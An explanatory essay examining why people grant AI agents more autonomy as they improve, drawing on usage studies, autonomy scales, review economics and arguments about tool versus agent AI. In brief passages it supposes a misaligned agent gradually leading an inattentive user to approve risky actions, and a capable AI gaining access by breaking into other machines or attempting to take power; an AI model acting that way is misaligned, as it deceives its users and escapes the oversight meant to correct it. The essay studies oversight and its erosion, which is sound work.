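# Why the autonomy granted to AI systems tends to rise with their capability

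## What does it mean that autonomy rises with capability?

The capability of an AI system is what it can do when allowed to try, as measured by tests or results. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps. The two can vary separately, since a company could limit a very capable system to a short list of actions and have someone check each one. In practice, people seem to loosen the controls as systems get better. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first reached the public as text boxes that answered questions. Developers now also sell them as agents, software in which the model runs commands, edits files or browses websites to finish a task someone has set. The sooner people loosen the controls after a system improves, the less time anyone has to study a powerful system before it controls much.

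### One model in three settings

Take a programmer at a payments company who uses the same coding model in three ways.

When the model works as an adviser, the programmer pastes a function that rounds yen incorrectly into a chat window, the model returns a corrected version, and the programmer decides whether to copy it into the code. When the same model works as an agent that asks before each step, it has access to the company's code and a command line, but each command it produces runs only after the programmer presses a key. When it works as an overnight agent, it has the same access, but the programmer writes out the task at six in the evening, goes home, and reads the result in the morning.

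Capability is the same in all three settings because the model is the same, though the adviser will fix fewer bugs because it cannot run the tests. That is why the definition includes the words "when someone lets it try". The chat window and the command line differ in action space, the set of actions that a system's tools and access make possible. A chat window allows only text, while a command line allows whatever the programmer's login can reach. Autonomy hardly rises between these two settings, since a person still decides on every change. It jumps in the overnight run, although the action space is the same as in the second setting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, illustrates the same distinction with one agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day unwatched, and another that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback.

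Authority is the set of actions that the owners permit, whether or not the system can do them well. Suppose the programmer's login also opens the live customer database, but the instructions forbid touching it. Deleting a table is then within the system's action space but outside its authority. In the second setting, human review, meaning a person's check of an action before it takes effect, would probably catch the attempt. Overnight, the instruction is the only safeguard unless someone has also locked the database.

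Researchers do not all use "autonomy" and "capability" in the same way. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the field, finds no standard definition even of "agent", and describes autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Autonomy in that sense is itself a capability, and it is nearly a tautology that the two rise together, because a stronger model needs less help. The claim is interesting, and could turn out to be false, only when autonomy means what people actually let the system do.

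### Scales of autonomy

The classic scale comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, and ranked the ways of dividing a decision between operator and computer. Later writers mostly copy a version from 2000, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
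2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

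The coding adviser is at level 4, the agent that asks before each step is at level 5, and the overnight agent is at level 7 if it leaves a report. Above level 6, a person can no longer stop an action before it happens, so the two-level move from asking first to running overnight is a bigger change than it looks on a ten-level scale.

In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that he and Verplank wanted the list to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't, and that they never intended it as guidance for designers. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single line from human control to computer control assumes that more of one means less of the other. He puts them on separate axes instead. A surgical robot can be highly automated and still give the surgeon finer control than before. An airbag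 is also highly automated, but it allows no human control because there is no time for any.

When a coding agent works overnight and leaves each change on a separate copy of the code, where the programmer can discard it, the work is highly automated but the programmer has given up little power. The programmer gives up more if the agent is also allowed to push changes straight to customers. So an increase in the amount of work machines do is not by itself an increase in the power people have handed over to them.

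Feng and colleagues base their newer scale on the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show the differences, they imagine a user in each role asking the same agent, with the same model, tools and computer, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The operator does the planning and searching while the agent suggests queries and code. The collaborator edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the rest at any time. The consultant can comment on the work and pause it but cannot take it over. The agent contacts the approver only in situations such as reaching a login screen or needing approval for a consequential action. The observer can only read the agent's log and switch the agent off.

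(The labels can mislead. An agent that must check with its user before every action sits low on this scale, even though its user spends the day approving things. The overnight coding agent belongs with the approver or the observer, depending on whether anything would make it stop and wait until morning.)

They conclude that autonomy can be "a deliberate design decision", separate from capability. If the same model can run at all five levels, its capability cannot determine the level. A fairly weak agent can also run unsupervised on a narrow, simple task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for companies, by analogy with an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature.

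This seems right as an argument about what is possible, but it relies on imagined cases and offers no data on which level developers choose. Feng and colleagues also concede that capability can influence autonomy, and their proposal for measuring autonomy links the two more closely. An evaluator would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks and give it the top rating if it reached a chosen pass mark on all of them. If it fell short, a person would give it gradually more help until it passed. The rating would reflect the least help the agent needs to pass, so a stronger model would earn a higher one almost by definition.

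One experiment also bears on whether autonomy can be separated from capability. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) scored the autonomy of agents in a simulated beer game, a standard exercise in which each firm in a supply chain orders stock from the next. Autonomy was only weakly related to costs. More of it helped firms nearer the factory and hurt those nearer the customer. The paper concludes that autonomy is "orthogonal to capability". That may be true in this game, but the result concerns whether autonomy improved performance, and it leaves open how much autonomy a manager would give a more capable model.

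### The claim

The claim is that, across many organisations, managers, programmers and others who deploy AI systems tend to let the systems act with less direction and approval as they become more capable. As with the tendency of tall parents to have tall children, exceptions are common, and no single exception refutes it.

The tendency also doesn't require anyone to decide that AI should have more autonomy. A programmer ticks the box that stops the software from asking permission to run a certain command. A team leader drops the second reviewer, who hasn't found anything since March. A vendor changes a default setting. These are small, often sensible choices, and people make them, not the model. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually lead an inattentive user to approve risky actions. That would be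 another way for autonomy to increase, but the tendency would exist even if every model were perfectly obedient.

People run together three different versions of the claim, and they need different evidence.

- **Better models get more autonomy.** The payments company let last year's model work only in the chat window, and lets this year's run overnight. To test this, one compares models of different strength on similar work.
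- **The same model gets more autonomy over time.** In January the programmer reads every command, and by June approves whole classes of them in advance. Capability has not changed at all here, so the cause must lie elsewhere, in experience with the model, in habit or in fatigue.
- **Autonomy spreads to higher stakes.** The overnight agent starts on internal test scripts, moves to the company website and ends up on the code that moves customers' money.

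Users grant AI systems more autonomy as they gain experience, which makes the effect of better models hard to isolate. They gain that experience during the same months in which developers release upgrades, so a rise in autonomy could come from either or both. To separate the two, a study would need to compare new users of a strong model with new users of a weak one, or follow long-standing users in the weeks just before and after an upgrade.

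Neither scale measures the spread to higher stakes. The agent stays at level 7 when it moves from editing test scripts to editing the payment code, though it can now do far more damage. Zheng and colleagues distinguish actions by whether they can be reversed. A team can undo a coding agent's change to stored code, but nobody can undo a command that an agent has sent to a chemical process. A full description of an agent's position therefore needs to include at least how far a person is involved and what happens if the agent is wrong.

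### Why it matters

Suppose the danger of an AI system depends mostly on the power people have granted it, meaning the accounts, machines, money and decisions under its control. Developers then have a valuable period between when a dangerous system becomes capable of serious harm and when it has enough access to do that harm beyond repair. During this period, they can watch it do real work and learn from small failures, such as the loss of a night's code. A ten-year lag between capability and power would give them plenty of time to do this, but they would have very little if most customers switched off the approval prompts within a few weeks of a release.

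The starkest version of this worry is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that engineers will not get the unlimited retries that science usually allows, because at some point a failure to give an AI the right goals will leave nobody able to correct the mistake. This situation is called the "first critical try", which Joe Carlsmith's essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) ties to the first point at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

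Carlsmith also gives reasons to be less pessimistic. People sometimes get a complicated thing right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising under similar enough conditions where the stakes are lower. They can also learn from AI failures that fall short of catastrophe, including by catching a system in an attempt to take power. Both depend on the period when a capable system has little autonomy, because that is when the practice would take place. The core worry, as he describes it, is that this kind of practice may not work with AI systems.

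The assumption about granted power can also fail. A capable enough system might get access that nobody gave it, for example by breaking into other machines, and then its formal permissions would matter much less. So the argument is strongest for systems that could do great harm with the right access but could not get that access on their own. In systems more capable than these, capability is dangerous more or less directly, and a cautious owner gains less by withholding permissions.

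### What would count against it

The claim that better models get more autonomy would be wrong if organisations gave several successive generations of better models the same permissions for the same kind of work. The relation would be reversed if developers regularly gave their strongest models less freedom because those models were the most dangerous. A single strong model that was tightly restricted would not refute the claim, since everyone agrees that this is possible.

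If experienced users of a single model approved and interrupted its actions at the same rate as beginners, that would suggest autonomy doesn't rise as people use a model for longer. Usage records like those that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published can settle this question, but benchmark scores cannot. To test whether high stakes limit autonomy, one could look for fields where machines have matched or beaten people for many years and a person still makes the decision. One such field might be an exception, but many of them, especially where mistakes kill people, would suggest that autonomy stops spreading at about the point where it would start to matter most.

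Autonomy might also rise just as fast in products whose models had stopped improving. The trend would then be real, but capability would not be its cause. Falling prices, better interfaces or users' familiarity with the products could each produce it.

All of these tests can mislead because an agent's formal level of autonomy can diverge from its real one. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for agents that need approval. If a programmer presses the approval key four hundred times a day without reading, the agent is at level 5 under the company's policy but in practice at about level 7. Anyone who counted only the written rules would wrongly conclude that the limit had held.

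## Are people giving AI agents more autonomy?

Programmers are giving AI agents more autonomy, by most published measures. The evidence outside programming is thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite. Showing that autonomy has risen is also much easier than showing that better models caused the rise.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with Claude. Some of the data comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest comes from the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. There the researchers could see individual tool calls, such as a single search or email, but could not link them into sessions. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it. Figures that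 depend on judgment, such as whether a task was complex or whether a person was involved, are therefore a model's estimates.

### What changed in Claude Code

A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the user interrupts it. The median turn length stayed near 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also steady. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then declined somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was partly because the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

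The best-known number in the study covers a tiny share of what Claude Code does. The flat median isn't strong evidence against a rise in autonomy, because newcomers delegate less, and many of them joining could hold the median down even while each user was delegating more.

Turn length is a poor proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes sooner, and so does an agent that splits its work among several helpers. If next year's model does the payments company's overnight job in forty minutes, the programmer is giving it no less autonomy. Turn length can also overstate autonomy, since an agent waiting for a slow test can have a long turn without deciding anything.

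Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn this off. Accounts with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic has a sensible explanation for these two seemingly contradictory results. A beginner who rejects a bad command at the prompt doesn't need to interrupt the agent, while an experienced user lets it run and steps in when it goes wrong. The rising interruption rate suggests that some experienced users are watching, but the researchers acknowledge that it could also mean they bring harder tasks. Even these users interrupt only 9% of turns, and nobody knows how many of the remaining turns they watched.

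By contrast, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Of the study's results, this one best fits the idea that autonomy rises with capability, since people have less reason to intervene when an agent gets stuck less often. But the staff also gained practice over those months, and the product kept improving.

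Some limits on autonomy come from the model. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval before an action made up 11%. A developer could change this behaviour by training the next model differently, which would raise or lower autonomy without any user deciding to.

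### How far it has spread to higher stakes

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or looking for unknown security flaws.

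People may watch complex tasks less closely because these tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one impractical. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users. The figures are rough. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% probably overstates the involvement in the records. But a customer may also review the agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. And because the sample is made up of tool calls, an agent that makes a hundred small edits counts a hundred times.

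The researchers also had Claude score each action for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk but only 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

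This is a single snapshot, so it cannot show whether autonomy is moving towards higher stakes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, provides weak evidence that it is. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it and configuring systems, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Mistakes can start to reach customers once software is deployed, although a person may still approve every command in a session that deploys it.

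Most developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) said they want limits on the autonomy of coding agents. Of these developers, all of whom use such agents, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% said they watched its output and intervened when needed. These preferences and habits are self-reported, and the developers might act differently when busy.

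### Has the rise continued?

The best independent check is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from programmers who agreed to have them logged in public. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour, so long runs also appear outside Anthropic's own records. Users interrupted only 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they pushed back afterwards by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure, so they still supervised the agents a lot.

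The clearest trend in *SWE-chat* is the rise of "vibe coding" sessions, which Baumann and colleagues define as those where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the programmer finally saved to the project. Such sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% eight months into the data. This measures how much work users delegate more than how much autonomy they grant, since a user can still dispute every line the agent writes. Even in vibe-coding sessions, the most common type of user was what the researchers call an "expert nitpicker". Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, against 56% when the two shared the writing, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether the code suited users better or users checked it less. Code from vibe-coding sessions had about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per saved line as code that people wrote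 themselves.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues at OpenAI studied the company's own agent, Codex, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). They estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, and by May it had reached 25.6%, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

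That increase is striking, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that a model estimated the task lengths from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their queries. The "at least one" threshold is also easy to meet, because people who use Codex more have more chances to meet it. And users may still supervise the agent while it works on a large task.

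The number of tasks that people run in parallel may be a better sign of autonomy than turn length, which doesn't capture parallel work. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* reports that about half of Codex users now run more than one task at once at some point in a day, up from less than a third in mid-April. Four agents that each run for fifteen minutes do an hour of work in total, but their user can follow only one at a time.

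Some figures don't show a rise in autonomy. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a recurring study of how people use Claude, separates "automation", where the user hands over a task with little further input, from "augmentation", where the user and Claude work on it together. An earlier edition classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, against about half of use in the Claude.ai chat product. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found slightly more augmentation in both places in February 2026 than in November 2025. On Claude.ai, augmentation rose only from 52% to 53%, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. The same article reports a sharp fall in automation on the API and attributes it to a change in how workflows are classified.

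A change of one point in three months is close to nothing. Still, chat users did not start to delegate more even though Anthropic released a stronger model in that time, which counts against any simple version of the claim that autonomy rises with capability. Perhaps the people who wanted to delegate had moved to Claude Code, leaving a more hands-on group in chat. If so, studies of a single product would miss a rise in autonomy that came from people switching products.

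The evidence from companies is mixed. *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. No more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function, such as IT or marketing.

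"Scaling" in this survey means wider use. A bank with five hundred agents that each need a person's approval to act would count, while a small firm with one agent that nobody checks might not. The survey is therefore decent evidence that large companies are moving agents out of pilot projects, but weak evidence about how closely they supervise them. Scaling was flat among smaller firms, which could buy much the same models as the large ones, so something other than capability probably held them back.

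### Better models or more trust?

Anthropic argues that rising capability doesn't fully explain why the longest turns grew. If it did, turn length should have jumped with each new model. Instead it rose steadily, which suggests that users were building trust and trying more ambitious tasks while the product improved.

This seems right, but it only rules out the idea that capability is the sole cause, which few people believe. An effect of capability could look smooth, because users take weeks to discover what a new model can do and don't all discover it at once. Anthropic's chart also plots a seven-day average, which slightly blurs any jump.

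Later data does contain something like a jump. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, reports a 99.9th percentile turn length of 94 minutes in its customers' Claude Code records for 2026. The longest turns stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes with the model Opus 4.6, spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption of its successor, Opus 4.7, then settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish concludes that new models extend how long agents can run. But 90 minutes is within the old model's range, so the spike may only reflect enthusiasts testing a new release. The recorded times also include idle time, and one agent in the sample was recorded as running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

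(Jellyfish also reports that human involvement was low in 83% of the longest turns, against 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. This is less alarming than it sounds. A turn ends when the user types something, so a very long turn will contain little typing almost by definition.)

The apparent growth of trust with experience in the approval figures could partly reflect which users stayed and which model they had by then. The curve covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keen to delegate from the start, while more cautious people may have stopped at, say, session 30 and so be missing from the later part of the curve. A user's 750th session was also quite possibly on a newer model than their tenth.

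There is better evidence that causes other than capability matter. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates autonomy from 1 to 5 by how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in the company's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work. Most of the gap came from people delegating more of the work in Claude Code when doing the same kind of task. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

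Claude Code users choose the strongest models more often, which could have explained the difference. But when the researchers looked only at sessions on Sonnet, a mid-range Claude model, Claude Code was still 0.26 points higher. They conclude that the product probably matters more than the model. That goes a little beyond the data, because people who want to hand over a whole job will tend to open Claude Code. The comparison does show that people give the same model quite different amounts of autonomy.

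Claude Code also takes more actions per prompt for users who understand the task better. In its follow-up on Claude Code, Anthropic found that a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve, with expertise measured by understanding of the task, not experience with Claude. The difference is much smaller in a regression that controls for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. With those controls, each step up a five-point expertise scale was associated with about 9% more actions, or roughly 40% more from bottom to top.

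Johnston and colleagues make a similar argument from OpenAI's data. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for other organisations' accounts and 16.5% for individuals. They reason that if only capability mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model is available. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and plenty of colleagues to learn from, whereas an outside company may first have to decide which files an agent can open. Similarly, the developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that the autonomy developers reported varied much more between developers than between kinds of task.

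Capability still matters. People don't leave an agent to run overnight if it fails after ten minutes. It seems likely that capability limits which work is worth handing over, and that habits, products and employers determine how much of that work people do hand over. The records so far support the claim about habits, products and employers better than the claim about capability.

### The deployment overhang

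Anthropic thinks models could handle significantly more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If this gap exists, autonomy could keep rising for some time even without better models, as users and companies let existing ones do more on their own.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, roughly a seventh as long. But METR's estimate refers to how long a person would take, not how long Claude would run, so the ratio doesn't show what share of the available autonomy people were using.

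Comparing METR's figure directly with turn length would be a mistake, and Anthropic warns against it. METR's figure measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to complete it, while turn length measures how long the agent ran. A model might take twenty minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours, so a 42-minute turn could contain more than five hours of human work. METR also lets the model work alone in a test environment where errors have no consequences, whereas in real use the agent stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

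What an agent "could handle" also depends on how reliable it needs to be. METR's five hours is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Hardly anyone at the payments company would leave an agent alone with the billing code on those odds, and where a mistake is expensive, the required success rate might be 99% or higher. At that standard, the overhang could be much smaller or nonexistent. It is probably real for low-stakes, reversible work such as test scripts, where a failed run wastes a few minutes. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that customers give it less autonomy than it can handle. The staff figures are better support than the comparison with METR, because staff intervened less and got better results, but the figures come from one unusually expert company.

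### How to separate capability from trust

A company that makes agents could largely settle this question with an experiment. It would give a random half of several thousand long-standing users a new model for two months and leave the other half on the old one, with the same interface, price and default permissions for both groups. The company would track how often each group turned on auto-approval, which commands they stopped checking, how often they interrupted the agent, and whether they began to let it access live systems.

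Suppose both groups start with auto-approval in 30% of sessions, and after two months the old-model group is at 34% and the new-model group is at 36%. Time and habit then account for four points of the new-model group's six-point rise, and the better model accounts for the other two. Without the comparison group, all six points would look like the effect of the upgrade.

The company could also announce the upgrade to only some of the people who received it. If only the people who were told loosened their controls, the cause would be the new model's reputation rather than anything users had noticed in its work. A parallel test on new users would remove the effect of habit.

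Users with a better model will probably attempt harder tasks, which could raise interruptions even if trust has grown, so the researchers would need to compare similar tasks. Two months might also be too short, because auto-approval in Anthropic's data rose gradually over hundreds of sessions, and a two-month study would miss an effect that takes half a year to appear.

A before-and-after comparison without random assignment would be cheaper, with users who stay on the old model as the comparison group. But people choose when to upgrade, and those who upgrade first may have been about to delegate more anyway, which could explain Jellyfish's spike.

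## Why is a capable system worth more when it acts alone?

Checking a machine's work takes time and money, and the fewer mistakes the machine makes, the less each check is likely to save. An owner who cares only about costs should therefore stop checking once mistakes are rare enough. A simple calculation gives that threshold and shows that some kinds of work are far from it.

### The break-even error rate

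Suppose each action by the payments company's agent goes wrong with probability *e*, and an uncaught error costs the company *L* dollars. Human review costs *r* dollars per action and catches a share *q* of the errors. Review then prevents an average loss of e × q × L dollars per action. Skipping it saves money when that loss is less than r, which happens when e is below the break-even error rate, r/(qL).

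Suppose an agent issues refunds, each error costs $1,000, and a human review costs $5 and catches half of all errors. The break-even error rate is 5/(0.5 × 1,000), or 1%. If the agent errs 3% of the time, each review saves $15 on average, for a net gain of $10. If next year's model errs 0.3% of the time, each review saves $1.50 on average, and the company loses $3.50 per review.

If the same agent changes the code that moves customers' money, an error could cost $10 million, and the break-even error rate falls to one in a million. At an error rate of 0.3%, each $5 review still saves $15,000 on average. So although the upgrade made refunds not worth reviewing, changes to the payment code are still well worth reviewing. This is one reason to expect people to keep the final decision in fields where mistakes can be fatal.

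People also tend to give better models higher-stakes work, and the value of a review depends on both e and L. If the error rate falls from 3% to 0.3% while the agent moves from refunds to work where a mistake costs $50,000, the average saving from a review rises from $15 to $75. When the stakes grow faster than the error rate falls, an owner should give a better model less autonomy.

The owner also has to estimate the error rate. If an agent has made no errors in n similar actions, a statistical rule of thumb puts its true error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Three hundred error-free refunds would support a rate below 1%, and a busy company could process that many in an afternoon. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take three million error-free changes to the payment code, so an agent could be good enough to do expensive work like this alone long before anyone could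 show it.

Both q and L can vary. Reviewers who rarely find an error tend to pay less attention, which lowers q and raises the break-even rate. L is the loss to whoever decides whether to review, so if customers bear most of the loss from a bad change, the company will stop checking earlier than its customers would like.

A human reviewer can also make the results worse. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to spot blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and the person picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the other side's program could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. Once the person causes more errors than they catch, review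 isn't worth having even if it takes no time or money.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a task used to take people nine hours, plus one hour for a manager's check, and a machine now does the work. If the machine is twice as fast as people, the work takes 4.5 hours, and dropping the check multiplies output by about 1.2. If it is fifty times as fast, the work takes about eleven minutes, and dropping the check multiplies output by about 6.6.

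If the human step takes a share *h* of a task's original time and the machine does the rest *s* times faster, the task takes h + (1−h)/s of the original time with the person and (1−h)/s without. Removing the person therefore multiplies output by 1 + hs/(1−h). The gain is proportional to *s*, so a faster machine increases the benefit of removing the person even if the machine is no more accurate than before.

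This is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the benefit of speeding up the others. In Gwern's example from high-frequency trading, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each trade, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. That is a severe disadvantage against rivals who trade without an overseer.

The break-even calculation can include the cost of delay in r. If making a customer wait for a refund costs the company $45 in lost business, on top of the reviewer's $5, the break-even rate for refunds rises from 1% to 10%. For the $10 million error, it would rise only to one in 100,000.

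The formula probably overstates the pressure in ordinary offices. It describes a single task, and a company with many separate tasks can avoid the slowdown by paying for more reviewers. The delay matters most when each step depends on the last, as in trading or tracking down a bug. Other slow steps may also remain. If the agent still has to wait an hour for a supplier to reply, removing the manager's hour can at most double the speed.

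### Review in practice

Software companies are already running short of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. Developers submit their changes as pull requests, which other people check before the changes join the main code. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only by a factor of 1.5.

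The company kept up mostly by sending less of the work to people. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Late in the study, the company began to let AI tools approve some changes without a person.

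An automated reviewer can make human review less valuable. Suppose a person would catch half of the errors in refunds, but a cheap AI tool catches four-fifths of those first. The person then catches only a tenth of all the errors, so q falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the break-even error rate rises from 1% to 5%. The company could reasonably drop human review of refunds even though the agent that issues them has not improved.

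Quality didn't visibly suffer at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that only reverted earlier changes stayed about flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They would be even worse at detecting a slight rise in the chance of a $10 million error, and review is worth the most for such errors.

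The study also can't show that better models caused people to review less. The researchers tried to estimate how much each of three model releases raised output, then ran the same test on an invented release dated August 2025. They found as large an effect for the invented release as for the real ones. Most likely, AI weakened human review at this company by producing more code than people could read. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and was keen to use them, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

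Academic publishing may have a similar problem. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) points out that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle, and predicts that AI systems will end up both writing and reviewing papers. That prediction isn't backed by data. If it comes true, people will have handed reviewing to AI because there are too many papers to read, whether or not AI is good at judging them.

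### Agents as better learners

Some people who worry about advanced AI have proposed keeping it as a "tool AI", which answers questions and leaves people to approve and carry out any action. Gwern thinks this arrangement is unstable for two reasons. The first is that agents are worth more economically, because people want results more than advice. For example, they would rather be driven to their destination than be given directions. The second is that agents will be more intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system learn and think.

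*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about an adviser that has to find the best plan using its owner's resources. The adviser is one of those resources, so if the payments company asks it for the cheapest way to cut refund errors, the best answer may be to let it handle the refunds. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues more directly that AI laboratories build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

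An agent can do anything that a tool that only gives advice can do, because it can always decline to act and give advice instead. It can do better where action helps. Gwern notes that this argument assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

He then lists the choices that a system can make. It can decide which parts of an input to focus on and how long to work on a hard problem. During training, it can pick the examples it would learn most from. Developers can also let systems design other systems or run experiments to collect new data.

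A system can learn much more effectively when it chooses its own data. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a chemical reaction starts, somewhere in a range of 1,000 degrees. With readings taken at random temperatures, it would need about a thousand to find the point to within about a degree. If it can choose each temperature, it can test the middle of the range, discard half and repeat, which takes about ten readings. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, the Go program, which first learned to predict human moves and then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

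I find the economic argument stronger than the one about intelligence, at least as an explanation of autonomy.

 

Much of what Gwern counts as action doesn't involve granting a system autonomy in the world. AlphaGo played millions of games against itself with access only to a board. A chatbot that concentrates on the relevant part of a question still only answers the question. Large language models also acquire much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text that they don't select. So a developer could train a system by letting it act in simulations and then sell it only as an adviser.

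The argument does apply when the useful information is available only while doing the work, like the results of tests that the coding adviser cannot run. A person could run each test and paste in the result, but the system would then have to wait for a slower human each time. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train. He also accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

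### Services instead of agents

The best-known alternative comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes that very advanced AI could take the form of a large collection of services, including some that develop new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This excludes any system that pursues an open-ended goal indefinitely.

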